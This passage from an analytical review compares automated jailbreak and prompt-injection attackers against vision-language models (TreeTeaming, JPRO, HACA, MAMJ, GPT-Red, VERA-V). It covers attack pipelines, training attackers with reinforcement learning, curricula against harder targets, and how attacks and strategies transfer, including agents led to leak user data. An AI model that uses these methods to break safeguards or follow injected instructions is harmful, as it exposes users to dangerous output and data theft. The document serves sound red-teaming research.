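The increase could come entirely from leaving the worst attacks out of the average. The checker rejected 7.5% of a sample of 200 attacks. Given the success rates in the table, dropping that share of attacks would raise Gemma-3's rate to about 91% and GPT-4o's to about 84%, even if the attacks succeeded on no additional questions.

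Li and colleagues seem to have kept all 500 questions in the calculation. SafeBench has 50 questions per category, and with the checker on, every category's published success rate is an even whole number, as it would be if all 50 questions counted. The category rates for GPT-4o also average exactly 87.6%. If all the questions were kept, discarding an attack can raise the rate only if a better one takes its place.

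The checker therefore probably improves the attack, since GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 44 more questions when it was used. Some of this gain may come from extra tries, as the paper doesn't explain whether a discarded attack counts towards the five attempts. An evaluator who reruns the test should count both the attacks generated and the attacks sent.

The checker is also less thorough than its headline accuracy suggests. One person reviewed the 200 sampled attacks and found that 27 had strayed from their strategy. The checker had caught 12 of these. Li and colleagues point out that 91.9% of the attacks it passed followed their strategy, compared with 86.5% of all the attacks before filtering. The checker compares each attack only with its strategy, so it can pass an attack that has drifted from the original harmful question.

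### TreeTeaming's judges and costs

Llama Guard 3, the main judge, classifies each answer as safe or unsafe. Replacing it with GPT-4o mini changed the success rate by less than one point for 11 targets and raised it by 2.2 points for GPT-4o. Three people also labelled 200 answers. Llama Guard 3 matched the majority label on 91% of them, and GPT-4o mini on 94%.

These are good results for single answers, but a judge's false alarms matter more over repeated attempts, because one is enough to count a question as broken. If a judge wrongly flagged 3% of harmless answers at random, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 14% over five attempts and 90% over 75. Real mistakes are less random, and Li and colleagues don't report how many of the disagreements were false alarms. A more useful check would be to have people read only the answers that counted as successes.

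TreeTeaming also reports similar averages on MM-SafetyBench. But some of the category scores can't be simple success rates. The malware category has 44 queries, so a score of 99.5% is impossible with one verdict per query. The scores may be averages over several runs.

A full evaluation took an average of 11.75 hours per target. Generating one attack took 78.4 seconds, and each decision by the orchestrator took 42.8 seconds. Applying 15 strategies to 500 questions one at a time would take about 163 hours, so the system must have run at least 14 attacks in parallel. The 11.75 hours is elapsed time, which depends on the hardware, and the total computing time is much larger. Reusing strategies from an earlier target cut the elapsed time to 6.82 hours.

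### JPRO and the shared helper

JPRO's planner draws on a library of tactics to write five plans for each harmful request. For each plan, the attacker holds a conversation of up to seven turns with the target and sends a picture with every message. The modifier checks each picture against the plan and corrects it if necessary. After each answer, the verifier rates the answer's harmfulness and relevance from 1 to 5 and suggests changes. If either score drops, that plan starts again. The attack succeeds when an answer scores 5 on both.

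Zhou and colleagues compared JPRO with IDEATOR on 2,000 requests from RedTeam-2K and 200 from HarmBench:

| Target | IDEATOR, RedTeam-2K | JPRO, RedTeam-2K | IDEATOR, HarmBench | JPRO, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.85% | 75.50% | 53.0% | 71.5% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 57.75% | 73.20% | 46.5% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4o | 51.35% | 60.95% | 49.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 63.45% | 73.40% | 68.5% | 75.5% |
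| GPT-4.1 | 54.00% | 67.45% | 58.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.75% | 65.45% | 61.0% | 67.0% |

The JPRO paper reports an average advantage of 13%. The 12 differences in the table average 12.9, so the 13% is in percentage points. The relative increase is about 23%. The advantage was about 19 points on the two small open models and 10 on the commercial ones.

Every method in the comparison used GPT-4.1 as its helper, so a stronger attacker model can't explain why JPRO won. But JPRO also used GPT-4o to check pictures and guide the attack, and unlike IDEATOR, it kept the target's earlier replies in the conversation.

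The number of attempts is a bigger problem. JPRO can send 35 messages per request, plus any from restarts. Zhou and colleagues used IDEATOR's official code but don't state its budget, which is usually 21. With 21 turns against GPT-4o on RedTeam-2K, JPRO succeeded on 43.35% of requests using three plans of seven turns and 37.90% using seven plans of three turns, both below IDEATOR's 51.35%. JPRO needed 30 turns to match IDEATOR. If IDEATOR did run with its usual budget, JPRO's lead on this target may come entirely from making more attempts.

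Further attempts hardly helped. An eighth turn raised the success rate from 60.95% to 61.70%, and two extra plans raised it to 61.25%. The researchers suggest that JPRO's tactics are limited and that GPT-4o is firmly trained against some requests. They also prove that JPRO with unlimited search would find every weakness a target has, but the proof assumes that JPRO can generate every possible attack, which is in doubt. JPRO may have stopped improving because it couldn't generate new kinds of attack, so the plateau is weak evidence of how safe GPT-4o is on the other 38% of requests.

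GPT-4o guided the attack, gave the final score and was one of the targets. The verifier and the final judge use the same five-point scale, and an attack needs the top mark from both. As with ARMS, this overlap could have inflated the scores, and the study has no test with an independent judge.

### HACA and its unequal attackers

HACA's library holds 30 techniques from earlier research in six groups of five. Three groups are for text and three are for images. The planner picks one technique from each group, which allows 15,625 combinations. The DeepSeek model then writes the text and a description for the image generator. Zhao and colleagues tested 350 requests from seven SafeBench categories, leaving out legal, financial and health advice. Search-based methods could make up to ten queries per request, and a harm score of 4 out of 5 counted as a success, a lower threshold than JPRO's.

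| Target | IDEATOR | HACA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.57%, 3.82 queries | 97.71%, 1.90 queries |
| InternVL-3.5 | 81.43%, 3.15 queries | 99.14%, 1.72 queries |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.57% | 97.71% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 90.29% | 99.71% |
| VLGuard | 61.43% | 83.14% |

The two methods used different attackers. IDEATOR used GPT-4.1, which also judged the answers for both methods, and HACA used the DeepSeek model. The 33-point difference on GPT-5 therefore combines the effects of the library, the planner, the attacker model and how often that model refuses to write attacks. IDEATOR also had fewer than half its usual attempts. Zhao and colleagues list TreeTeaming among their comparison methods but give no scores for it, so there is no direct comparison between two systems that split the attack into roles.

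HACA's low query count seems plausible. The researchers recorded how often the planner chose each technique against GPT-5 and how often the attack then worked. In every group, the counts add up to 947 attempts and about 492 successes, so roughly half of single attempts worked, or one success per 1.92 attempts. But these counts must come from a larger run, since 350 requests can't produce 492 successes if each attack stops at its first success.

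There is another reason to doubt the InternVL-3.5 comparison. For each category, the paper gives an average harm score and a success rate, both based on 50 requests. In the results for IDEATOR and HADES, another image attack, on the four targets other than GPT-5, 18 average scores appear more than once, and 15 of those have the same success rate every time. For example, an average of 3.54 appears with a success rate of exactly 68% on four different targets, although many different sets of 50 scores have that average. Independent measurements would rarely match this often, so readers have good reason to ask for the raw scores before relying on IDEATOR's 81.43%.

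VLGuard, a small version of LLaVA with extra safety training, resisted HACA better than GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The safety training is one likely reason, as it was for the early Llama models in the text-only study, but VLGuard may also have misunderstood some of the more complicated attacks.

### Extra roles compared with a stronger attacker

All three teams switched off or replaced parts of their systems. These tests allow a rough comparison between adding structure and using a better model:

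| System | Change | Target | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeTeaming | Add the checker | GPT-4o | 78.8% | 87.6% |
| TreeTeaming | Replace an unsorted list of strategies with the tree | GPT-4o | 71.8% | 87.6% |
| TreeTeaming | Gemini 2.5 Pro replaces Qwen2.5-72B as actuator | Qwen3-VL-235B | 76.4% | 89.8% |
| TreeTeaming | The same replacement | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.6% | 63.2% |
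| JPRO | Add the verifier's guidance | GPT-4o | 50.35% | 61.70% |
| JPRO | GPT-4.1 replaces Qwen2.5-VL-72B as planner and attacker | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.0% | 67.0% |
| HACA | Planner replaces random choice | GPT-5 | 94% | 100% |

Structure and model strength have effects of similar size here, mostly between 6 and 16 points. The targets and requests differ, so the table can't show which matters more in general.

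TreeTeaming's replacement test is good evidence of how the attacker's strength affects results, because Li and colleagues kept the same scaffold and search limits and tried each attacker on four targets. Against Qwen3-VL-235B, replacing Qwen2.5-72B with the stronger Qwen3-Max added 8.8 points in the actuator role, which writes the attacks, and 4.2 in the orchestrator role, which chooses the strategies. A better model therefore seems to help more as the actuator. Gemini 2.5 Pro did even better in that role, though it can also read images, which may account for some of its lead.

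Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an exception. Upgrading the actuator to Gemini 2.5 Pro made the attack succeed on only eight more of the 500 questions, which could be chance. ARMS scored about 80% against the same target with GPT-4o as the attacker, although on different requests, which suggests that higher success rates were possible. Against a target like this, new techniques may help more than a stronger attacker model.

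JPRO's advantage over IDEATOR on GPT-4o seems to come entirely from the verifier's guidance. Without that guidance, JPRO scored 50.35%, a point below IDEATOR on the same requests. The modifier also raised the final success rate and reduced the number of steps, but Zhou and colleagues show its effect only as a curve.

With a weaker helper, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, as planner and attacker, JPRO reached 58.5% against InternVL2.5 on HarmBench, 12 points ahead of IDEATOR with GPT-4.1. The extra roles and attempts more than made up for the weaker model. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same version of JPRO was two points behind IDEATOR. JPRO scored 4 to 9 points lower on all three targets with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the helper than with GPT-4.1. Zhou and colleagues note that Gemini refused to help more often, which limited the benefit of its general ability.

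Zhao and colleagues compared HACA's planner with random choice on 50 requests about illegal activities. The planner had little room to improve on random choice there, because IDEATOR had already succeeded 88% of the time against GPT-5. It succeeded on three more requests than random choice did and cut the average number of queries from 3.24 to 1.90. Text techniques alone reached 94%, so the library and the model that wrote the text accounted for most of the success on these requests. The malware requests would be a better test of the planner, since IDEATOR succeeded on only 36% of them and HACA on 98%.

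## MAMJ and GPT-Red: training an attacker instead of choosing a stronger one

In the systems described so far, an evaluator who wants more successful attacks has to improve the scaffold or switch to a better attacker model. ARMS and TreeTeaming store what worked, but they don't change the model that writes the attacks. An evaluator can also train that model to attack, as Perez and colleagues did with Gopher in 2022. If training works well enough, general benchmark scores would not reliably show which attackers are dangerous.

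### How MAMJ trains its attacker

In *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker*, Cui, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker in two stages, first by rewriting its instructions and then by changing its weights. They call the method Meta-Adaptive Multimodal Jailbreaking (MAMJ). The attacker is Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. It can read images, but MAMJ uses it only with text. For each harmful goal, the attacker writes a message and an image description. The image generator Z-Image then draws the picture, and GPT-4o answers. GPT-4o also scores the answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counts as a success.

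The first stage changes only the strategy prompt, the standing instructions on how to build an attack. It works on three goals at a time:

1. The attacker tries the three goals with the current prompt.
2. A critic, the larger model Qwen3.5-122B, examines each failed attempt and suggests what to change.
3. The same large model combines the suggestions into one revised prompt.
4. The attacker tries the three goals again. If the revised prompt succeeds more often, MAMJ tests it on 26 other goals and stores it. Otherwise MAMJ discards it.

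The next round starts from one of the stored prompts. A run ends after 156 attacks, which by the researchers' count covers 13 rounds and only two accepted revisions. They did seven runs and kept the prompt with the best score on the 26 goals. A single goal changes that score by almost four points, so this was a rough way to choose between prompts.

The second stage keeps the prompt and trains the model with reinforcement learning. The attacker writes four attacks for each goal, and the judge's scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, serve as rewards. Each attack's advantage determines whether training makes similar attacks more or less likely:

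advantage = (reward − average reward of the four) / standard deviation of the four

If the judge scores the four attacks 1, 1, 3 and 5, the rewards are 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the advantages are about −0.9, −0.9, 0.3 and 1.5. If all four get the same score, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that goal. This stage used 7,680 attacks and took about 12 hours on 48 high-end GPUs.

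### The same attacker in every method

To separate the effect of training from the strength of the model, Cui and colleagues ran every competing method with the same untrained attacker and the same image generator. VisCo, like IDEATOR, revises each attack after seeing the target's answer. These are the results on the 1,680 goals in MM-SafetyBench:

| Target | VisCo (4 rounds) | IDEATOR (3 rounds) | MAMJ (2 rounds) |
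|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.2% | 61.9% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 48.0% | 56.7% | 79.3% |
| Seed 2.0 | 55.8% | 62.9% | 83.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different success rates for MAMJ (81.0%, 78.9% and 82.3%). It also gives a lead of up to 24.1 points over the best competing method, but the largest lead in the full results is 22.6 points. In those results, FigStep, a fixed attack, has the same success rate on GPT-4o as on Gemini in each of the 13 categories, so one of those rows is probably a copying error. Neither problem is large enough to change the order of the methods.

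The control rules out a better starting model as the reason MAMJ won, but the methods still differed in other ways. IDEATOR had only three attempts per goal instead of its usual 21, which lowers its success rate considerably. MAMJ also had thousands of practice attacks against GPT-4o, on goals that the researchers generated with MM-SafetyBench's own procedure. They removed near-copies of the test goals, but the practice and test goals are still of the same kind.

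MAMJ's lead over IDEATOR against GPT-4o shrank from 20 points on MM-SafetyBench to 9 on SafeBench, which MAMJ had not trained on. The success rates on SafeBench were 87.8% and 79.0%. The lead shrank partly because both rates were closer to 100%, which left less room for a gap. But MAMJ's advantage also fell when measured in odds, which adjust for this, from 2.8 times IDEATOR's odds of success to 1.9 times. Some of what the attacker learned therefore seems specific to MM-SafetyBench.

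More than half of MAMJ's lead over IDEATOR on GPT-4o came from four categories: legal opinions, financial advice, health consultations and government decisions. Based on the published percentages, MAMJ succeeded on 179 more of the 555 goals in these categories than IDEATOR did. On the other 1,125 goals, which include malware, fraud and physical harm, MAMJ succeeded 88% of the time and IDEATOR 74%. An evaluator mainly worried about serious harm should expect a lead closer to 14 points than the overall 20.

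Because GPT-4o was the target, the judge and the source of the training rewards, the attacker could have learned to write attacks that produce answers GPT-4o overrates. Cui and colleagues had Seed 2.0 rescore the answers, and MAMJ's rate fell by less than one point. This is reassuring, but both judges used the same scoring instructions and no people checked the results.

### What each stage adds

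The researchers also tested each stage separately against GPT-4o:

| Attacker | ASR |
|---|---|
| Generic prompt, original weights | 35.4% |
| Revised prompt, original weights | 68.7% |
| Generic prompt, trained weights | 63.2% |
| Revised prompt, trained weights | 82.0% |

Rewriting the prompt nearly doubled the success rate without changing the model. It needed about 1,100 attacks across the seven runs, a seventh of what the reinforcement learning used. Much of the benefit came from looking at several failures together. The success rate was only 56.4% when the critic's suggestions from one failure at a time went straight into the prompt.

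The two stages together multiplied the odds of success by about 8. On Panfilov and colleagues' text-only curve, raising an attacker's MMLU-Pro score from 0.40 to about 0.69 gives a similar gain. The comparison is rough because the attacks and scoring differ, but it suggests that training for the task can raise attack success as much as a large improvement in general ability.

Some of the gain may come from fewer refusals instead of greater skill. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking has had safety training, and a refusal to write an attack would earn no reward, so the second stage would train refusals away. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) shows that reinforcement learning can turn a safety-trained model into an effective attacker, even for goals that weren't in its training. Cui and colleagues don't report how often their attacker refused before and after training. Refusals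 can't have been very common, though, since IDEATOR succeeded on more than half of the goals with the untrained model.

Defences reduced MAMJ's advantage over IDEATOR. With AdaShield protecting GPT-4o, MAMJ's success rate fell from 82.0% to 52.7% and IDEATOR's from 61.9% to 48.0%, a gap of less than five points. With either of two filters that check the target's answers, MAMJ still led by 13 to 15 points. MAMJ's attacker was not trained against any of these defences, and it might have done better if it had been.

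Training is also expensive. Cui and colleagues estimate that MAMJ becomes cheaper than three rounds of IDEATOR only after about 8,900 attacked goals, or more than five passes through MM-SafetyBench. Image generation accounts for about 97% of the training cost.

### How the attacker compares with its targets

Cui and colleagues give no general benchmark scores for the attacker or its targets, so any ranking is rough. GPT-4o, a chat model from 2024, scored lower than Qwen3-235B on general benchmarks. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking is smaller than Qwen3-235B but newer, and it reasons before it answers, so it is probably stronger than GPT-4o. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 are newer flagship models and are probably stronger than the attacker.

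If this ranking is right, MAMJ trained on a weaker target and then succeeded almost as often against two stronger ones it had never seen. This is good evidence that a trained attacker can work beyond its training target. But IDEATOR, using the untrained attacker, also did about as well on Gemini and Seed 2.0 as on GPT-4o, so the three targets may be similarly vulnerable to this kind of attack, whatever their general ability.

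Cui and colleagues argue that MAMJ transfers better than its competitors, citing the smaller variation in its results between targets. Its highest and lowest rates are about four points apart, compared with six for IDEATOR. This difference is small, and IDEATOR starts afresh on each target, so its variation doesn't measure transfer.

MAMJ leaves the image generator unchanged. Cui and colleagues examined failed attacks and found that most were refusals by the target rather than bad pictures, so they expected little benefit from training the generator. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had tried training one, Red Team Diffuser, in *Reinforced Diffuser for Red Teaming Large Vision-Language Models*. Gemini wrote image descriptions, and reinforcement learning trained a diffusion model to draw pictures that led LLaVA to continue a sentence offensively. The share of toxic continuations rose from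 58.0% to 68.7%. Searching for better descriptions accounted for about six of the 10.7 points. Training the generator accounted for the rest, only about six more toxic continuations out of 132. The test measured offensive language rather than answers to harmful requests.

### Self-play in GPT-Red

OpenAI announced GPT-Red in July 2026. Its main task is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something a model reads while working for a user, such as a web page or an email. The attacker tries to make the model act against its user, for instance by sending private data to a stranger.

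Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, started with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained it through self-play. In self-play, an attacker and a group of defender models train against one another. Each round goes like this:

1. The training system selects a task, a defender and a place where the attacker may insert material.
2. The attacker receives a goal, tries out attacks on the defender and submits one.
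3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, such as those that alter something a real attacker couldn't reach.
4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the task.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Once the defenders learn to resist one kind of attack, that kind stops earning rewards and the attacker has to find another. Wallace and colleagues also tried training the attacker alone, but those attackers did worse against defenders they hadn't trained on. Using only one defender in self-play also tended to produce a narrow range of attacks. The researchers give no figures for either experiment. MAMJ trained only on GPT-4o and transferred well, so the problem doesn't always arise.

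GPT-Red's full training run used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. Few evaluators could repeat it, and OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use.

### GPT-Red, frozen GPT-5.5 and human red-teamers

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a public competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), in which people tried to plant instructions that AI agents would follow. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios. The target was GPT-5.1, an older model than the one GPT-Red started from. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%.

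Training accounts for only part of the 71-point difference. GPT-5.5 without the extra training did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could try attacks on the target first, and GPT-Red did better still with the same number of tries. Comparing GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 is the fairer test of training, because GPT-Red began as the same model, but some of GPT-Red's lead may still come from GPT-5.5 refusing to write certain attacks. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

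In a second test, a clear strong-to-weak case, both models attacked a coding agent that ran on GPT-5.4 mini, a small model from an earlier generation. The attackers had to get the agent to leak data in ten tasks, none of which GPT-Red had trained on. Each attacker made three runs and could carry lessons from one task to the next. GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easier tasks but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. Ten tasks is a small sample, but the result suggests that being more capable than the target isn't enough to find all of its weaknesses.

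None of these comparisons shows how well GPT-Red attacks with images. Its training included images, such as altered screenshots and scanned documents, and Wallace and colleagues give examples of pictures it made. But they don't report a separate success rate for image attacks, and they say GPT-Red had less training on these than on text. It also had less training on jailbreaks, so its results may not carry over to the kind of attack that MAMJ and IDEATOR use. All the results come from OpenAI, and outsiders can't check them without access to the model.

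### Trained attackers and newer targets

GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4% in the competition scenarios, which seems to fit Panfilov and colleagues' observation that specially trained attackers often do poorly on newer targets. But OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so the low rate is weak evidence of how the model would fare against a different attacker.

In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained another prompt-injection attacker, starting from Qwen3-4B, a text model with only four billion parameters. Before training, it never succeeded against Luna and Terra, two versions of GPT-5.6. Training it directly against either of them didn't help, because it never received a reward to learn from.

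Reinforcement learning of this kind needs groups of attempts that contain both successes and failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance that a group of K attempts contains both is

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

A group of four attempts has an 81% chance of including both successes and failures when the success rate is 35%, about where MAMJ's attacker started against GPT-4o, but only a 0.4% chance when the rate is 0.1%. An attacker therefore needs some initial ability against a target to learn from it.

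Yin and colleagues got around this by training the attacker on progressively harder targets. After training on GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra, it succeeded on 45.0% of the test cases against Terra within ten attempts, and on 93.8% against Luna. These results show that a very small attacker can break much more capable models after the right training. They are compatible with OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol, another version, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, because the models and tests differ.

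The attacker's success depended heavily on which model it practiced on first. When it started on GPT-5-nano and then trained on Luna, it succeeded against Luna within ten attempts 87.5% of the time. When it started on GPT-4o mini instead, that rate was 1.4%, apparently because GPT-4o mini was so easy to attack that the attacker learned little it could use against a harder target.

Other studies find that training on easy targets transfers badly. In *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), an attacker trained on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 91% on familiar tests and 42% on unfamiliar ones, and training on stronger or mixed targets improved transfer. In *Heads of Security* (2026), three attackers trained against versions of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, succeeded 54% to 90% of the time against GPT-4o mini but never against GPT-5. They sent GPT-5 a fixed set of attacks and couldn't adapt to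 it, so their failure doesn't prove that GPT-5 would withstand an attacker trained on it.

After training on Terra, Yin and colleagues' attacker also worked on six models it hadn't been trained against, with success rates within ten attempts ranging from 22% to 95%. The rate for one of them, a newer model called GPT-6-Luna, was 47%. The attacker was trained only on tasks involving GitHub, a site for sharing code, and its success rate against GPT-6-Luna was 80% on GitHub tasks but 15% on shopping tasks.

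These results are a serious problem for predictions based on general benchmarks. Training took the same small model from complete failure to frequent success against frontier targets, probably without improving its general knowledge much. Panfilov and colleagues' curve may still describe attackers without special training, but it can't show that a model is safe from attackers that score lower on exams, because someone may have trained one of them to attack models.

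General ability may still matter a great deal for trained attackers. A more capable model is more likely to have the early successes that training needs, and OpenAI chose its best model as the starting point for GPT-Red. None of these studies compared weak and strong models trained in the same way. Running MAMJ on several sizes of Qwen3-VL would test this directly, and the test would include images.

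Evaluators who use a trained attacker also have to keep it up to date. The attacker trained on Terra succeeded on 22% of test cases within ten attempts against Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. After further training on the previous version, Muse Spark 1.2, it succeeded on 74% against Muse Spark 1.3. A developer who tested Muse Spark 1.3 only with the older attacker would have thought the model far safer than it was.

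## VERA-V and the reuse of attacks across models of different strength

Developing attacks against every new model is slow and expensive, so evaluators would like to reuse old ones. Whether an old attack works on a new target may depend on its source, the model it was developed against.

The claim that a more capable attacker writes better attacks is easily confused with the claim that attacks developed on a strong source model also work on weaker models. To test the first, researchers have to change the attacker and keep the target the same, as Li and colleagues did when they tried three models as TreeTeaming's actuator. Testing the second requires changing the source model while keeping the same attacker. IDEATOR's challenge set changed both at once, so it can't test either claim separately. VERA-V allows a cleaner test of the second claim because one small model wrote the attacks on every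 source.

### How VERA-V learns to attack

*VERA-V* (Liao, Lochab and Zhang, 2026) uses Vicuna-7B, a text model from 2023 with seven billion parameters, as the attacker. For each attack, Vicuna-7B writes two short texts. One becomes lettering in an image, and the other is a prompt for an image generator. The target receives the lettering and the generated image in a single composite picture, along with unrelated images and a fixed message.

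Most of the earlier systems search for individual attacks that work. VERA-V treats the task as learning a probability distribution over pairs of texts, in which pairs that break the target are more likely. It does this by adjusting a small set of weights added to the attacker, so as to maximise

L(θ) = E[ log P(y\* | g(x_t, x_v)) + log P(x_t, x_v) − log q_θ(x_t, x_v) ]

Here x_t and x_v are the two texts, g turns them into the target's input, and y\* is a harmful answer. The attacker's distribution q_θ has adjustable weights θ, and E is the average over the pairs the attacker generates.

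The first term is higher when the target is more likely to answer harmfully. The second favours plausible text. The third rewards variety, because a pair that the attacker writes often has a high q_θ, which lowers the term. This term is 0 for an attacker that always writes the same pair and ln 100, or about 4.6, for one that chooses evenly among 100 pairs.

An outsider can't see the target's probabilities, so a judge's harmfulness score replaces P(y\* | g(x_t, x_v)). VERA-V trains an attacker with reinforcement learning separately for each harmful request, using up to five rounds of eight attacks and stopping at the first success. MAMJ instead trains one attacker for all requests.

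On 200 HarmBench requests, VERA-V succeeded 72% of the time against Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 77% against InternVL3-8B, 61% against GPT-4o mini and 68% against GPT-4o, averaged over two judges. The attacker, Vicuna-7B, is probably less capable than all four targets, so these are weak-to-strong attacks. The best of the three fixed attacks in the comparison reached 14% on GPT-4o, presumably with far fewer than 40 attempts.

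VERA-V's success seems to come mostly from training the attacker rather than from repeated attempts. On 50 requests against GPT-4o mini, the attacker succeeded 66% of the time with training and 8% without it, even though the untrained version had at least as many attempts. But the attacker's weights change at most four times before the last round of attacks, so a gain this large is surprising and deserves an independent check.

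Liao and colleagues also tried other attackers on 50 requests. Vicuna-7B succeeded on 80% of them, Mistral-7B on 76% and Llama-3-8B on 70%. The accompanying text gives 94% for Vicuna-7B, but the paper's other tests of the same configuration agree with 80%. Llama-3-8B is newer and generally more capable than Vicuna-7B, so these results don't support the idea that stronger attackers do better. They are also only weak evidence against it, because the gap is just five requests and Llama-3-8B may have refused more often.

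### What happened when the attacks moved

The researchers then took the attacks developed on each model and tried them on the other three:

| Source | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | – | 36.5% | 16.5% | 27.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 57.0% | – | 19.0% | 32.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.0% | 66.0% | – | 43.0% |
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 51.0% | 25.0% | – |

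Attacks that moved down, from the commercial models to the open ones, succeeded 61% of the time on average. Attacks that moved up succeeded 24% of the time. This looks like strong support for developing attacks on a strong source, but the open models are also easier to break, whatever the source. Averaging the table by type of model separates the two effects:

| Source | Open targets | Commercial targets |
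|---|---|---|
| Open | 47% | 24% |
| Commercial | 61% | 34% |

Switching from an open to a commercial source model adds 10 to 15 points, while switching from a commercial to an open target model adds 23 to 27. Most of the difference between commercial-to-open and open-to-commercial transfer therefore comes from how easy the target is to attack. The source still seems to matter, because on each of the four targets, attacks from every commercial source did better than attacks from every open one.

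Liao and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's better reasoning about images and more robust safety mechanisms, which they argue force the attacker to find a stronger attack. Such an attack also works on models with weaker protection, whereas an attack good enough for a small model fails on a large one. They cite earlier work for this idea, including the PAIR paper. Their explanation of the measured success rates is conjecture, because no experiment separates the effect of GPT-4o's reasoning from that of its safety training.

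Training length may also explain the difference. Training stops at the first success, so attacks on an easy source get fewer rounds of improvement. If the attacker kept training on Qwen2.5-VL-7B for as long as it needs on GPT-4o, its attacks might transfer better, even though the source would be no stronger.

### The GPT-4o mini exception

Attacks developed against GPT-4o succeeded against GPT-4o mini only 25% of the time, while attacks developed against GPT-4o mini succeeded against GPT-4o 43% of the time, even though GPT-4o mini is the smaller and less capable model. Liao and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o mini refuses more readily, citing OpenAI's published safety evaluations, in which it often matches GPT-4o and sometimes refuses more. If they are right, attacks transfer better when they are developed against a model that resists them, and that model's general capability matters less.

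The paper's own results give this explanation mixed support. GPT-4o mini was about seven points harder to attack directly than GPT-4o on the HarmBench requests, but slightly easier on a second set of 100 requests. The best of the fixed attacks succeeded about twice as often against GPT-4o mini as against GPT-4o. GPT-4o mini was also more vulnerable on IDEATOR's base set and in JPRO's tests.

Another explanation is that GPT-4o mini sometimes misunderstood attacks that the attacker had developed on a more capable model. The researchers don't report how often each model refused, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

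The two open models don't fully fit the pattern either. InternVL3-8B was slightly easier to attack directly than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but attacks developed on InternVL3-8B transferred better, reaching 57% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B compared with 36.5% in the other direction. The difficulty of attacking a model is therefore only a rough guide to how well attacks developed on it will transfer.

### Reusing the idea instead of the attack

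TreeTeaming keeps written strategies as well as finished attacks, and Li and colleagues tested how well each transfers. In the first test, they sent the finished text-image pairs unchanged to a new target model. In the second, they gave the actuator the strategies developed on the source model and had it write new attacks for the new target. Qwen2.5-72B was the attacker throughout.

| Source | What moved | DeepSeek-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | GPT-4o |
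|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL | Finished attacks | 98.6% | 91.2% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-VL | Strategies | 98.6% | 97.2% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Finished attacks | 94.6% | 98.0% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Strategies | 97.4% | 98.0% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4o | Finished attacks | 98.8% | 97.8% | 87.6% |
| GPT-4o | Strategies | 98.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% |

Both approaches worked almost every time against the two open models, even though these models responded harmfully to only 2% and 10% of the plain requests. But attacks from one open model also succeeded against the other more than 90% of the time, so a stronger source could show little advantage on these two targets.

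Against GPT-4o, the stronger model, strategies that TreeTeaming had developed on DeepSeek-VL came within six points of those it had developed on GPT-4o itself, while finished attacks from DeepSeek-VL mostly failed.

The comparison favours strategies, however, because the actuator could revise each new attack up to five times after seeing GPT-4o's answers, while the finished attacks could not be revised. A fairer test would give the actuator the same number of attempts without borrowed strategies.

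An earlier result suggests that the strategies do contribute to the attacks' success. TreeTeaming succeeded against GPT-4o on about 72% of questions when it used an unsorted list of strategies developed on GPT-4o itself. Strategies from DeepSeek-VL's tree did about ten percentage points better, even though DeepSeek-VL is a much weaker model.

Sending only attacks from an older model to a stronger one could make the stronger model look much safer than it is. An evaluator should therefore keep a description of each attack's strategy and have an attacker write new attacks from it.

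### Why pixel patterns rarely transfer

Gradient-optimised images transfer less well between models. Schaeffer et al. studied more than 40 open VLMs, adjusting the pixels of an image until it made a model give harmful answers to many different requests. This always worked on the model they were attacking, usually within 500 steps, whether or not its language model had received safety training. But the images had little or no effect on other models, even those that shared an image encoder or language model with the attacked one, so the failures can't be explained by the target being stronger.

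An image optimised against eight models at once worked on all eight but still failed on every model outside the group. Optimising it took about as many steps as attacking one model.

To find out when attacks transfer, the researchers tested nearly identical models. They optimised an image against one VLM and tried it on three others that had started from the same weights but had received additional training data. Scores for how harmful and useful the answers were rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60% on these three models, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Even training the attacked model further on its original data made the image much less effective. Transfer was strong only when they optimised an image against eight models closely related to the target.

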